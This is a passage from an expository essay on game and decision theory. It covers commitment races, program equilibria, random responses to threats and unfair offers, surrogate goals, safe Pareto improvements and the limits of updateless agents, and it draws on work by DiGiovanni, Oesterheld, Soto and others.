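Yudkowsky thinks that agents get into commitment races only if they respond foolishly to someone who has committed first. Committing first gains an agent nothing if others don't reward it. They can refuse unfair demands, or accept them only some of the time, so that the agent making the demand does no better than it would have with a fair one. Yudkowsky had long suspected that two very intelligent agents who understood each other would find some way to avoid defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, and he expects such agents to find a way around commitment races too.

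Anthony DiGiovanni disputes this in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He points out that in a prisoner's dilemma, both players can agree that cooperating would be better than both defecting, and they only need a way to bring it about. In Chicken, each driver wants to be the one who goes straight, so being able to carry out agreements doesn't settle which agreement to make.

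He also examines the policy of making a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. It works well if nearly everyone follows it with the same idea of fairness, or if the other party will choose the best response to it. But an agent with this policy refuses to adapt to other people's demands, because adapting would let them exploit it, and they may refuse to adapt to it for the same reason. Someone who is committed to demanding 90% can argue that a sensible opponent will see this and settle for 10%. The fair agent uses the same form of argument when it expects others to adapt to its policy, so it can't assume that nobody else will use it.

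DiGiovanni doesn't expect most agents to demand 90%. Fair demands are compatible with more of the demands others are likely to make, so they are usually less risky. But an agent that doesn't mind conflict much, or is confident others will back down, may still expect to do better by demanding 90%.

Updatelessness helps with part of the problem. If an agent punished a fair offer only because it had never heard of the other party's idea of fairness, it could later act on the commitment that a wiser version of itself would have made. But two updateless agents may each refuse to adapt to what they learn about the other's demand, because adapting would weaken their bargaining position. Each then commits as if it could not see the other's commitment, and because their priors may differ, their commitments may conflict.

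### A rock with "$9" painted on it

An agent that makes the best response to its opponent can lose most of the available money to something that doesn't reason at all. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* describes a game in which two players each name a whole number of dollars, starting from 1. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, both players get what they named. Otherwise they get nothing. Suppose one player is a rock with "$9" painted on it. The other player can get at most $1, so an agent that best-responds will name $1, and the rock gets $9. Two copies of the same agent would average at most $5 each, since there is only $10 to share.

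The "LDT" in the title is logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes FDT, but the essay's argument applies to any agent X. If X always names $1 against the $9 rock, the rock gets $9 from playing X, while another copy of X would average at most $5. If X sometimes names more than $1 against the rock, it gets nothing those times and averages less than $1, while a rock with "$1" painted on it would get $1 every time. Either way, some rock does better than X against some opponent.

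One objection is that a rock has no use for $9. If somebody put the rock there and will collect the money, that person is the real opponent, and the agent should consider how that person would respond to its policy. If nobody put the rock there, the agent should take the $1, just as a driver should swerve to avoid a fallen tree.

The agent may not know which kind of rock it faces. Suppose a proportion n of its opponents are natural rocks, and the rest are people who will put out a rock if they expect it to work and will otherwise split the money equally. An agent that always yields to rocks gets $1 each time. One that never yields gets nothing from natural rocks and $5 from everyone else, or 5(1 − n) dollars on average. Never yielding is better if natural rocks make up less than 80% of its opponents.

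The essay accepts that an agent can't do as well as the rock simply by deciding to imitate it. An opponent who yields to natural rocks may refuse an agent that always names $9 in the hope of profiting. Readers objected that such a game isn't a fair problem, because the result depends on why the player names $9. That objection doesn't apply to opponents who yield to anyone they believe will name $9, whatever the reason.

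### Programs that read each other

Commitments clash partly because each side makes them without knowing the other's. Suppose instead that each player submits a computer program, which can read the other players' programs before it chooses an act. Game theorists call this a program game. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 were the first to show that it makes new outcomes stable. Their program for the prisoner's dilemma is

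```
if the other program is identical to this one: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

In the twin prisoner's dilemma from an earlier section, two players who submit this program get 1,000,000 each. If one player submits any other program, her opponent's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1,000. Neither can gain by changing her program, so the pair is an equilibrium.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, extended this idea to any game with finitely many players and acts. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. For each player i he defined a threat point,

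vᵢ = min (over the others' strategies) of max (over i's own strategies) of uᵢ

where uᵢ is the player's expected utility. It is the lowest payoff that the others can hold her to if she makes the best response to whatever they do. Tennenholtz proved that the players can get a set of payoffs in some program equilibrium if and only if

- they could produce those payoffs by each choosing a strategy independently, and
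- every player gets at least her threat point.

Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. Tennenholtz proved his by writing a program that contains each player's assigned strategy and instructions for holding any player to her threat point. Everyone submits this same program. If all the texts match, each program follows its player's assigned strategy. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold her to her threat point.

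In Chicken, each driver's threat point is 1, the payoff from swerving when the other goes straight. Both drivers can therefore swerve in a program equilibrium if each program goes straight whenever the other's text differs from its own. It is also an equilibrium for one driver always to go straight and the other always to swerve, since the one who swerves gets 1 and could not get more by changing her program. Some equilibria are bad for both drivers, such as one in which each program goes straight 77% of the time, so that they crash in 59% of their meetings and average 1.04. Neither driver could gain by submitting a different program, because the other's program would then always go straight.

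Suppose each side in the threat game submits a program that reads the other's before acting. The target's program decides whether to pay, and the threatener's decides whether to do the harm. The target's threat point is −50, since the threatener can always harm it, and the threatener's is 0, since the target can always refuse to pay. In one equilibrium, the target refuses and isn't harmed. In another, the target pays 10 because the threatener's program would harm it if it submitted any program that didn't pay. If the threatener could choose how much to demand, there would be an equilibrium for every demand up to 50.

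### Making the programs less brittle

Tennenholtz's equilibria also require everyone to submit exactly the same text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other writes it in Python, they will defect against each other. Some researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate, but this may be impractical when it is hard to prove anything about the other program, as with a large neural network.

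Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, instead proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of them cooperates immediately. The others then copy this in turn, so both players cooperate. With ε at 5%, there are 19 nested simulations on average. An opponent that always defects meets cooperation only 5% of the time. With the payoffs from the twin prisoner's dilemma, it averages 51,000 instead of the 1,000,000 it could have had by cooperating.

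This doesn't extend easily to three players. A program that simulates two opponents, each of which simulates two more, may never finish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, also found a problem with simulating only one opponent, chosen at random. In their example, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects alone, she gets 11, and she still gets 8 if player 1 punishes her. She is worse off than if everyone had cooperated only if player 3 punishes her too, by defecting, which leaves her with 5. But player 1 then faces two defectors and must know which one is only punishing the other, and a program that has simulated only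 one of them can't tell.

Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which the programs use to coordinate how deep their simulations go. The programs can then reach any achievable payoffs that give every player more than her threat point. Cooper and colleagues also proved that programs that rely on simulation can't reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes without shared random numbers.

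None of this determines which equilibrium the players should aim for. In Chicken, if one driver wants both cars to swerve and the other wants to go straight while the first swerves, they will write different programs, no matter how well each program can read the other.

### Why program games don't need acausal dependence

DiGiovanni argues that when one program reads another, the link between them is causal, although people sometimes cite cooperation between programs as a success for acausal decision theories. Even an agent following CDT can cooperate this way. If it expects the other player to submit the program that cooperates with copies of itself, it will submit the same program, because doing so causes the other program to cooperate.

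Businesses make similar conditional commitments without any code. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions price-matching clauses and legal contracts, in which each party's commitment to honour the contract depends on the other's. If two shops promise to match each other's prices, neither can win customers by charging less, so both can charge as much as a monopolist, at their customers' expense.

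Acausal dependence could still matter earlier, when the players decide which programs to write. If two players reason in nearly the same way, each can treat her own choice as evidence that the other is writing a compatible program. A player following CDT would have to rely on other evidence, such as which programs people usually submit.

### Why a commitment can be best by your beliefs and still turn out badly

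A war always leaves its participants worse off than some agreement they could have made, since they could have divided things the same way without fighting. DiGiovanni thinks agents could still fight, however intelligent they are, because the choice that is best ex ante, by an agent's beliefs when it chooses, may not be best ex post, once the result is known. The drivers who each gave the other a 30% chance of binding herself made the best choice ex ante, but they crashed.

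Private information can have the same effect even if nobody binds themselves. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country A has a 70% chance of winning. If both know this, A expects 60 from a war and B expects 20, so both would prefer any agreement that gives A between 60 and 80. But if B thinks A is bluffing and has only a 30% chance, B also expects 60. They can't both get 60 out of 100, so they fight. A can't convince B just by claiming to be strong, because it would claim that even if it were weak, and it may have no way to prove its strength without giving away its plans.

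More intelligent agents should be better at estimating such chances and verifying each other's claims. That may not help if they have already made commitments, or if they avoid learning about each other because they don't want to be the one who adapts. Agreeing beforehand on a less harmful way to settle a clash might still limit the damage, which is the idea behind safe Pareto improvements.

### Procedures that do best only while they are rare

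V(D) treats other agents' procedures as part of the environment. This is reasonable when one agent chooses alone, but when every agent chooses by the same measure, their choices change the environment each was trying to predict.

Suppose a large population plays the game with the $10. Some people always name $9. The others respond to whoever they meet, naming $1 against someone who always names $9 and $5 against each other. The table shows how the two types do on average.

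| Share who always name $9 | Average for someone who always names $9 | Average for someone who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8.10 | $4.60 |
| 50% | $4.50 | $3.00 |
| 80% | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| 90% | $0.90 | $1.40 |

When few people always name $9, doing so is much better than responding. If people keep switching to whichever procedure does better, 80% of them will end up always naming $9. Both players will then get nothing in 64% of meetings, and everyone will average $1.80, compared with $5 if they had all kept responding. An adviser with a single client could tell her to name $9 while few others do, but if the adviser told everyone to do this, no one would get anything.

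With a fixed prior over opponents, one of these procedures still has the higher value, except at exactly 80%, where they tie. But as DiGiovanni observes, whether one way of bargaining is more effective than another depends on whom the agent will bargain with. Two equally capable agents that have met different opponents, or started with different priors, may each use the procedure that is best by its own beliefs and still ruin each other when they meet.

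Game theorists deal with this by looking for an equilibrium, where everyone's procedure is best given everyone else's. This removes the conflict between one agent's calculation and another's, but it doesn't pick out a single procedure, because by Tennenholtz's theorem there are usually many equilibria. Agents that refuse all threats do well in some of them, and agents that give in do well in others. An agent trying to maximise its expected value has to estimate which equilibrium the other agents are in or heading for, and they have to make the same estimate about it.

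## Can an agent yield to some threats without inviting more?

An agent that refuses every threat suffers the full harm whenever it fails to deter someone, but always giving in makes threatening it worthwhile. As a middle course, the agent can give in some of the time, as Yudkowsky suggests, or try to limit the damage a threat does if someone carries it out.

### Accepting unfair offers at random

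In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose she thinks $5 each is fair. If she accepts every offer, a proposer who knows this will offer as little as he can. If she rejects everything below $5, he does best to offer $5, but she gets nothing from a proposer who offers $4 anyway, perhaps because he has a different idea of what is fair.

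She can do better by accepting low offers some of the time. If she accepts an offer of x with probability a, the proposer expects a × (10 − x). This is less than the $5 he could have had by making a fair offer when

a < 5 / (10 − x)

So she accepts $4 with a probability just under 5/6, and $1 with a probability just under 5/9.

| Offer | Probability of accepting (just under) | Proposer's average (just under) | Responder's average (about) |
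|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 5/7 | $5 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 |
| $1 | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 |

The proposer gains nothing by offering less than $5, and an honest mistake hardly hurts him. Other rules also remove the incentive to make low offers. For example, the responder could accept $5 with probability 50%, $4 with probability 40% and $1 with probability 10%. The proposer would still do best by offering $5, but she would turn down far more money than necessary.

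The rule assumes that each offer is final. Suppose she accepts $1 with probability 5/9, but the proposer can come back with $5 if she rejects it. He then averages 5/9 × $9 + 4/9 × $5, or about $7.22, and she averages $2.78. As long as he can follow a $1 offer with a fair one, he gains by trying it if there is any chance she will accept, so she should reject low opening offers outright. She could announce that she will never consider a second offer, but she would miss good deals with people who come back because they have learned something new.

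### Giving in to threats at random

The same rule works for threats. In the last section, a threatener who had committed to carrying out his threats and treated all his targets alike profited only if more than a fraction L / (c + L) of them paid, where c is the demand and L is what he loses by carrying out a threat. A single target can make threats against it unprofitable by paying with a probability just below that fraction.

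| Case | Pays with probability just under | Average loss when threatened | Loss if it always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat game | 1/3 | 36.7 | 50 |
| Trading agent | 60% | $120 million | $150 million |
| Mechanical blackmail | 99.9% | about 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

The difference is largest in mechanical blackmail. The blackmailer loses 1,000,000 herself if the program runs, so even a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusal makes her plan unprofitable. To do better than an agent that always pays, an agent that always refuses must receive fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the threats a payer would get, while one that randomises must receive fewer than about half. In the threat game, randomising raises this limit only from 20% to 27%.

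However, the blackmailer in the original story predicts perfectly. If she can foresee how the agent's dice will fall, she will start her program only when the agent is going to pay, which is 99.9% of the time. The agent needs randomness that she can't predict. If it has none, it should always refuse to pay.

The agent also has to know roughly how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. If the blackmailer would lose only 100,000, an agent that pays 99.9% of the time gives her an average profit of about 900. If the agent has no idea how much she would lose, its only safe policy is to refuse every time.

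The agent also has to recognise threats correctly. A bank that will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage is giving a warning rather than a threat, in Schelling's sense, since it would rather have the house than go unpaid. Randomly refusing to pay some of the time would not discourage the bank.

### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

In the last section, A wanted a deal worth 66.7 to each side, B wanted one worth 50 to A and 100 to B, and neither would accept the other's. Suppose instead that both use the randomised rule and gain nothing if they fail to agree.

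If A proposes its own deal, B thinks A should get 50 but is asking for 66.7, so B accepts with a probability just under 50/66.7, or 3/4. If B proposes its own deal, A accepts with a probability just under 66.7/100, or 2/3. They now reach a deal most of the time, although each still follows its own idea of fairness.

They still fail a quarter or a third of the time, and would fail more often if their ideas were further apart. Each could reduce the failures by moving towards the other's idea after a rejection, but then an opponent would gain by pretending to believe in an extreme one. The other side also may not respond to the rule. An agent that follows the rule against the rock with "$9" painted on it names $1 just under 5/9 of the time and averages about 56 cents, while an agent that always yielded would get $1.

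Randomising removes the incentive to threaten the agent for anyone who takes its policy into account. Against people who ignore the policy, it loses less than always refusing, although each threat carried out does as much harm as before. An agent might still choose not to randomise if it expects most threateners to ignore its policy, in which case giving in loses less, or if it can't accept even a small chance of the harm.

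### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to change what people threaten. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann published the first account, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, in 2017. In his example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. If this works, Bob threatens to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

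The sphere is a surrogate goal, something an agent adopts so that threats target it instead of what the agent originally cared about. Alice should give in to threats about the sphere exactly as often as she would have to threats against her life. Suppose she faces the threat game and pays 80% of the time. Without the surrogate goal, her average loss per threat is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18. With it, her average loss by her original goals is 8, because the threats she refuses no longer harm anything she originally cared about. Bob still collects as much money as before.

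So a surrogate goal reduces the harm from conflict without changing the incentive to make threats, and Baumann thinks that incentive should stay the same. If making spheres is easier than murder, for example because it is legal, more people will try to extort money from Alice. If it is harder, her change of goals leaves Bob worse off, and he might punish her to discourage others from doing the same. He would target her original goals, since she doesn't yet care about spheres when she is deciding whether to adopt the new goal.

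This balance is hard to get right. The price of platinum may change, and some threateners may be able to get it more easily than others. Baumann's later essay *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes private information as a further obstacle, because the two sides often don't know how attractive each kind of threat is to the other. Bob may also prefer the original threat if Alice's relatives want her to live, because a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make the sphere puts pressure only on her.

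Bob also has to believe that Alice has changed. If he doesn't, he will still threaten her life, which leaves her no worse off than before. But once she really hates the sphere, she has a reason to keep quiet about it, so she should tell people before she makes the change. She would also have a reason to get rid of the new goal, or to protect the sphere with another surrogate. Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, thought this made the scheme fail. Baumann thinks Alice could avoid the problem by also caring about keeping her new goals.

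Few people can change their goals at will, though Baumann suggests that outrage at flag burning may work a little like a surrogate goal. The designers of an AI system could build in a surrogate goal from the start. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of treating threats about spheres like threats to its life. It would then sometimes give in to a threat to create a sphere that it doesn't care about, which will seem irrational to anyone who rejects the inheritance principle.

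### Fighting a simulated war

Two parties can also agree to settle a failed negotiation without real damage. They bargain as they otherwise would, but if they can't agree, they accept the result of a simulated war. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent.

In the last section, two countries fought over land because each thought it had a 70% chance of winning, though only A was right. If they simulate the war accurately instead, each avoids the loss of 10 from fighting, so A's average result rises from 60 to 70 and B's from 20 to 30. They don't have to agree about who is stronger, because each expects to be 10 better off with the simulation.

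However, making war less harmful may lead people to take more risks. In the last section's game of Chicken, drivers averaged 2.98 when a crash left them with −98. When a crash left them with 0, half of them threw away their steering wheels, so the average was only 2. Simulated conflict therefore helps reliably only if the parties keep bargaining as though war were as harmful as before. If they do, it reduces the harm from conflict without giving anyone a new reason to make threats.

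### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals and simulated conflict are both examples of a more general idea. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider players who send representatives to play a game for them, such as two governments that appoint commissions to handle a dispute. The players trust their representatives but can't predict what they will do. Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ a changed version of it, and Π(Γ) the outcome the representatives would reach in Γ. The changed game is a safe Pareto improvement if

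u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every player, with certainty

where u is what the players originally cared about. The inequality has to hold whatever the representatives would have done in the original game, so the players don't need to estimate the probability of a war or agree on which outcome would be fair.

In their main example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or hold back.

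| | Other country demands | Other country holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | −3 | 2 |
| Holds back | 0 | 1 |

These are one country's payoffs when both have armies ready, and the other's are symmetric. If both demand the desert, they go to war. The governments could instead tell their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash of demands as though it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same problem as before. But if both demand the desert, the result is a harmless disagreement that is really worth 1 to each country.

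Each government gives these instructions only if the other does too, because an unarmed country would otherwise be open to invasion. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can arise in an equilibrium of a program game like Tennenholtz's, as long as the original game would have given each player at least its threat point.

Their argument that the new game is safe needs two assumptions about the representatives:

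- **Dominated actions don't matter.** Representatives never choose an action if another would be better whatever the others did, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
- **Games of the same form get the same play.** If two games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs, the representatives make corresponding choices in both.

Both are plausible for representatives who care only about payoffs. The second is less certain for people, who often respond to what their options are called and how they came about. A general might hold back when a mistake means war but not when it means a diplomatic quarrel, even if his government has promised to punish him equally for both.

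### A token game

A government can't easily prove that its commission really has the new goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore study commitments that outsiders can verify by watching what the players do. One of these uses a token game, in which the players write down moves that have no effect by themselves. The players agree in advance what each result will lead to.

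In their example, melting ice has opened a sea route between two countries. Part of the route lies in each country's own waters, and the rest is in dispute. Each country can claim the whole route or only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Claiming the whole route is worse for a country than announcing a claim to the disputed part, whatever the other does. So by default, each country has two choices left, which are to claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement.

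| What the countries choose | Real dispute | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10 each | −4 each |

The countries can't easily agree on a single compromise. Each may expect to get about 5, but the most they can get between them is 7. They can do the following instead:

1. They sign a binding agreement to play the token game and act on its result.
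2. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together.
3. They use a public random number to choose a real outcome, with probabilities fixed in advance for each pair of answers.
4. They carry out that outcome, and anyone can check that they have done so.

Suppose only the first country writes "navy". Under the agreement, both countries then claim the whole route. The first country sends its navy with probability 2/3, and the second does with probability 1/3. The country that sends its navy gets 8, and the other, which only makes an announcement, gets −1. On average, the first country gets 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × (−1) = 5 and the second gets 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 8 = 2.

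Every payoff v in the real dispute becomes 0.6v + 2 in the token game. This keeps the form of the game the same, so a country that would have sent its navy should write "navy". Whatever would have happened, neither country is worse off. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for the case where both write "navy", but their formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve with an even chance of a real naval war or of joint control.)

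The agreement needs to keep some chance of war to be safe. If both countries writing "navy" led to certain joint control, worth 2 each, neither would risk anything by writing "navy". A country that would otherwise have got 5 could then end up with 2.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a computer can check fairly quickly whether a game has an improvement of this kind. They also consider disarmament, where the players promise not to use certain actions. Deciding whether any such promise would be a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. Improvements are easiest to find when all the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. They can then agree to replace any outcome that remains possible but is worse for everyone than another available one.

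### How often do safe improvements exist?

A token game with lotteries isn't enough for every conflict. Ordinary Chicken has two outcomes in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and in each, neither driver can do better without making the other worse off. No token game can improve on the crash while leaving both outcomes unchanged and keeping the form of the game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add other commitments, such as promises to destroy some of one's own winnings or to pay the other player. They test these on 350,000 random two-player games in which each player has three to nine actions.

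| What the players can commit to | Games with a safe improvement | Games where only one player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| A single outcome | 7.5% | 0% |
| New goals for representatives | 6.4% | 0% |
| A token game | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| A token game, and destroying winnings | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| A token game, and payments to each other | 46.3% | 33.0% |

Payments make safe improvements much more common, but usually only one player can gain from them. The other player has no reason to refuse, but no reason to go to any trouble either. Both can gain in about 13% of all the games. The payoffs were random numbers, so we can use the percentages to compare the methods, but not to estimate how many real disputes have a safe improvement.

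A bet with an outsider helps in the version of Chicken in which drivers averaged 2, where payments alone don't. The drivers agree that they will both really swerve, which gives them 6 in total, and they play Chicken only on paper. They then pay each other and the outsider so that each driver is left with what the paper result would have been worth. If both write "straight", they pay the outsider all 6 and are left with nothing, as after a crash. The outsider buys the right to these payments in advance. If half the drivers write "straight", the payments to the outsider average 2, so an outsider who expected this might pay up to 2. If the outsider pays 2 and the drivers split it equally, each driver's average rises from 2 to 3.

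This is safe only if the sale doesn't affect how the drivers play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the drivers make no other commitments before the sale, that the buyer can't influence them, and that they learn nothing from the price. They also assume that money can make up for whatever the drivers lose, which is doubtful if they are risking their lives.

### Why someone might decline

A safe improvement makes everyone better off if they play the game the same way they would have without it. But people may play differently because they know the improvement is available, a danger the Center on Long-Term Risk describes in its research agenda. If Alice is known to accept simulated wars, Bob may demand more from her, since he has less to lose if they disagree. He may also refuse to take part himself, hoping her willingness to compromise will make her easier to bully.

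Alice can protect herself from the first danger by taking part only if Bob's demands are the same as they would have been if she had refused. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this participation independence. This condition may not be enough. Bob might demand 60% whether or not she takes part, but only because he expected her to take part. If he had known from the start that she wouldn't, he might have demanded 50%.

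*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate. Each program works out what the original programs would have done and, if they would have clashed, proposes something better for both sides. Under certain conditions, every player prefers to use such a program, and nobody ends up worse off than if they had given in completely to the other side's demands. The conditions are demanding, however. Players must choose their programs independently, be able to check how each other's programs would have responded to different ones, and believe that players who opt out of renegotiation won't treat them more harshly for taking part.

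The players may also want different improvements. This happened in 8.4% of the random games with payments, which was most of the games where both players could gain. The players then have to bargain over which improvement to use, and they could fail to agree on that too. If they did, they would play the original game and lose only the improvement, unless they had made new commitments while bargaining.

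### Making commitments wait

A mandatory delay is meant to prevent clashes rather than make them less harmful. Everyone registers commitments with a shared authority, such as an international body or a public computer network, which records the time of each one. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and its maker can withdraw it before then. The party that committed later may decide whether to withdraw based on what the earlier party does, but the earlier party may not base its decision on what the later party does.

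Suppose the period is one minute. Alice commits to going straight, and one second later Bob does the same because he hasn't yet seen her commitment. Without the delay they would crash, but with it Bob can file the decision "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine". Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob withdraws his and swerves.

The parties file their final decisions in encrypted form, and anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment. Otherwise Bob could announce immediately that he would never withdraw, and there would be a new race to make that announcement.

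The waiting period also gives them time to find a better outcome. Suppose going straight while Bob swerves is worth 10 to Alice and −20 to Bob, who scrapes his car on a hedge. He could offer to stop, admit that she is braver, and pay her 1 if she stops too. If the admission is worth as much to her as winning, she gets 11 and he gets −1. She needs to be sure he will keep the deal, so a further rule lets an earlier party depend on a later one if both agree.

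The delay makes clashes less likely, but it doesn't remove the reward for committing first. It may even encourage aggressive commitments, because anyone who finds they were too late can still back out. People who expect to be faster or more ruthless than others have little reason to join and can make binding commitments elsewhere. Someone inside the scheme could also build a reputation for never withdrawing, so that even those who committed earlier give way. The scheme therefore works best if nearly everyone joins before they know who would benefit from staying out.

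## Where do the probabilities come from, and can the best policy be learned?

An updateless agent's policy is only as good as the prior used to choose it. Consider mechanical blackmail with a demand of 1,000 and a harm of 1,000,000, where some potential blackmailers are unresponsive and the rest predict perfectly. Refusing is the better policy if fewer than 1 in 1,000 are unresponsive. An agent whose prior puts that share at 1 in 10,000 will therefore refuse, but if the true share is 1 in 100, paying would be better.

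| Policy | Average loss the agent expects | True average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 | 10,000 |
| Pay | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent refuses because it expects to save 900 per encounter, but it loses an extra 9,000. Its arithmetic is correct, and it has chosen the best policy given its prior.

The opposite mistake costs less. An agent that believes the share is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000 will pay 1,000 when refusing would have cost it 100, so it wastes 900. An agent that is unsure which figure is right should refuse only if it gives 1 in 100 a probability below 1/11.

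### What an updateless agent can still learn

Whether the agent can notice its mistake after a few letters depends on its prior. Suppose it gives a probability of 95% to the lower share and 5% to the higher one. Refusing then has an expected loss of 595, so it refuses at first. But a refuser gets letters a hundred times as often if the higher share is correct, so under ordinary updating, a letter at the first encounter would raise the probability of the higher share from 5% to 84%. The agent never revises its prior, but it can behave as though it had learned from experience by choosing in advance the policy "refuse the first letter, and pay any that come later".

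An agent whose prior gave the higher share zero probability couldn't do this. It would attribute every letter to bad luck and keep refusing.

A policy that responds to experience also lets other people influence the agent. Once the first letter has come, every responsive blackmailer can foresee that the agent will pay the next one. A gang of blackmailers might even send the first letter to bring this about. They would lose 1,000,000 when the agent refused, but they would profit if they could then collect 1,000 from it more than 1,000 times.

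### Soto's trade-off

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto 2024) argues that problems like this are very general. New information helps an agent act well, but if the agent's actions depend on that information, others may be able to exploit the dependence.

His example is a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi. The predictor asks for the $100 if the digit is even and hands out the reward if it is odd. An agent that doesn't know the digit wants to be the kind of agent that pays. If it works out that the digit is even and lets this guide its choice, it will refuse, so it has a reason not to let its choice depend on the digit. But knowing the digit, or the mathematics needed to find it, could be useful elsewhere. The agent usually doesn't know exactly where. If it did, it could plan to use the digit only there.

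Soto argues that the agent only moves the problem if it learns everything first and decides afterwards which information to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can influence it through what the agent learns. Otherwise, the agent is being updateless.

Updatelessness doesn't prevent commitment races, because an agent's prior may favour committing before it has thought much about its opponent. Greater intelligence may not help either. Making a Go program stronger helps it beat human players but not copies of itself, and Soto thinks bargaining between very capable agents is more like playing a copy.

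He also doubts that updateless agents would always do well. They bet heavily on their priors, like gamblers who bet all their money whenever the odds favour them and eventually lose it all. Agents that update avoid the worst clashes, but they may lose most of what they have to agents that exploit them. He thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent AI systems would settle on the same well-defined degree of updatelessness.

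Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't refuse to learn, since they can respond to new information as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the agent still has to use its prior to decide which of its acts should depend on which information, and may decide badly if the prior is bad.

One suggested compromise is for an agent to update on its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to stop thinking, and it could still refuse a blackmailer whose letter it had read. It would do badly in the case with the digit of pi, but such cases are probably rare. Soto objects that it isn't always clear whether something is a calculation or an observation, and that other agents might not follow the same rule. An agent that committed itself before thinking could take advantage of one that thought until it saw that it should give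 way.

The trade-off matters only for information that makes the agent easier to exploit. If an agent estimated the share of unresponsive blackmailers from old court records, for example, today's blackmailers could not change its estimate. Soto accepts that agents may learn to recognise kinds of information that are usually safe to use, though he doesn't expect a simple rule to identify all of them.

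### Revising a prior that left something out

A prior can also be wrong because the agent never thought of some possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a way for updateless agents to deal with this.

In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first and foresees perfectly what she would do. She gets 0 if he swerves and she goes straight, −1 if he goes straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she will go straight whatever he does. A "crazy" predictor always goes straight, like an unresponsive threatener. If p is the probability that he is crazy, the policy of always going straight has an expected payoff of −10p for Alice, and the policy of swerving when he goes straight has a payoff of −1. Swerving is better if p is above 1/10.

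Suppose Alice has never considered that a predictor might be crazy. She plans to go straight, expecting the predictor to swerve. Then he goes straight, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. A closed-minded agent would keep to its plan. An open-minded updateless agent asks what prior it should have had if it had thought of this possibility at the start, and follows the policy that is best by that prior.

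This differs from ordinary updating. A normal predictor would have swerved if he had foreseen that Alice would go straight. If she updated on his move while still planning to go straight, she would conclude that he must be crazy, and so she would swerve. An open-minded Alice doesn't treat his move as evidence. If she decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 5%, she goes straight even after seeing his move, because −0.5 is better than −1. If she decides on 50%, she swerves.

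A normal predictor can exploit this. If he foresees that she will swerve as soon as she thinks of crazy predictors, he will go straight so that she thinks of them.

| Alice's approach | Result against a normal predictor | Result against a crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 |
| Open-minded, with a revised p above 1/10 | −1 | −1 |

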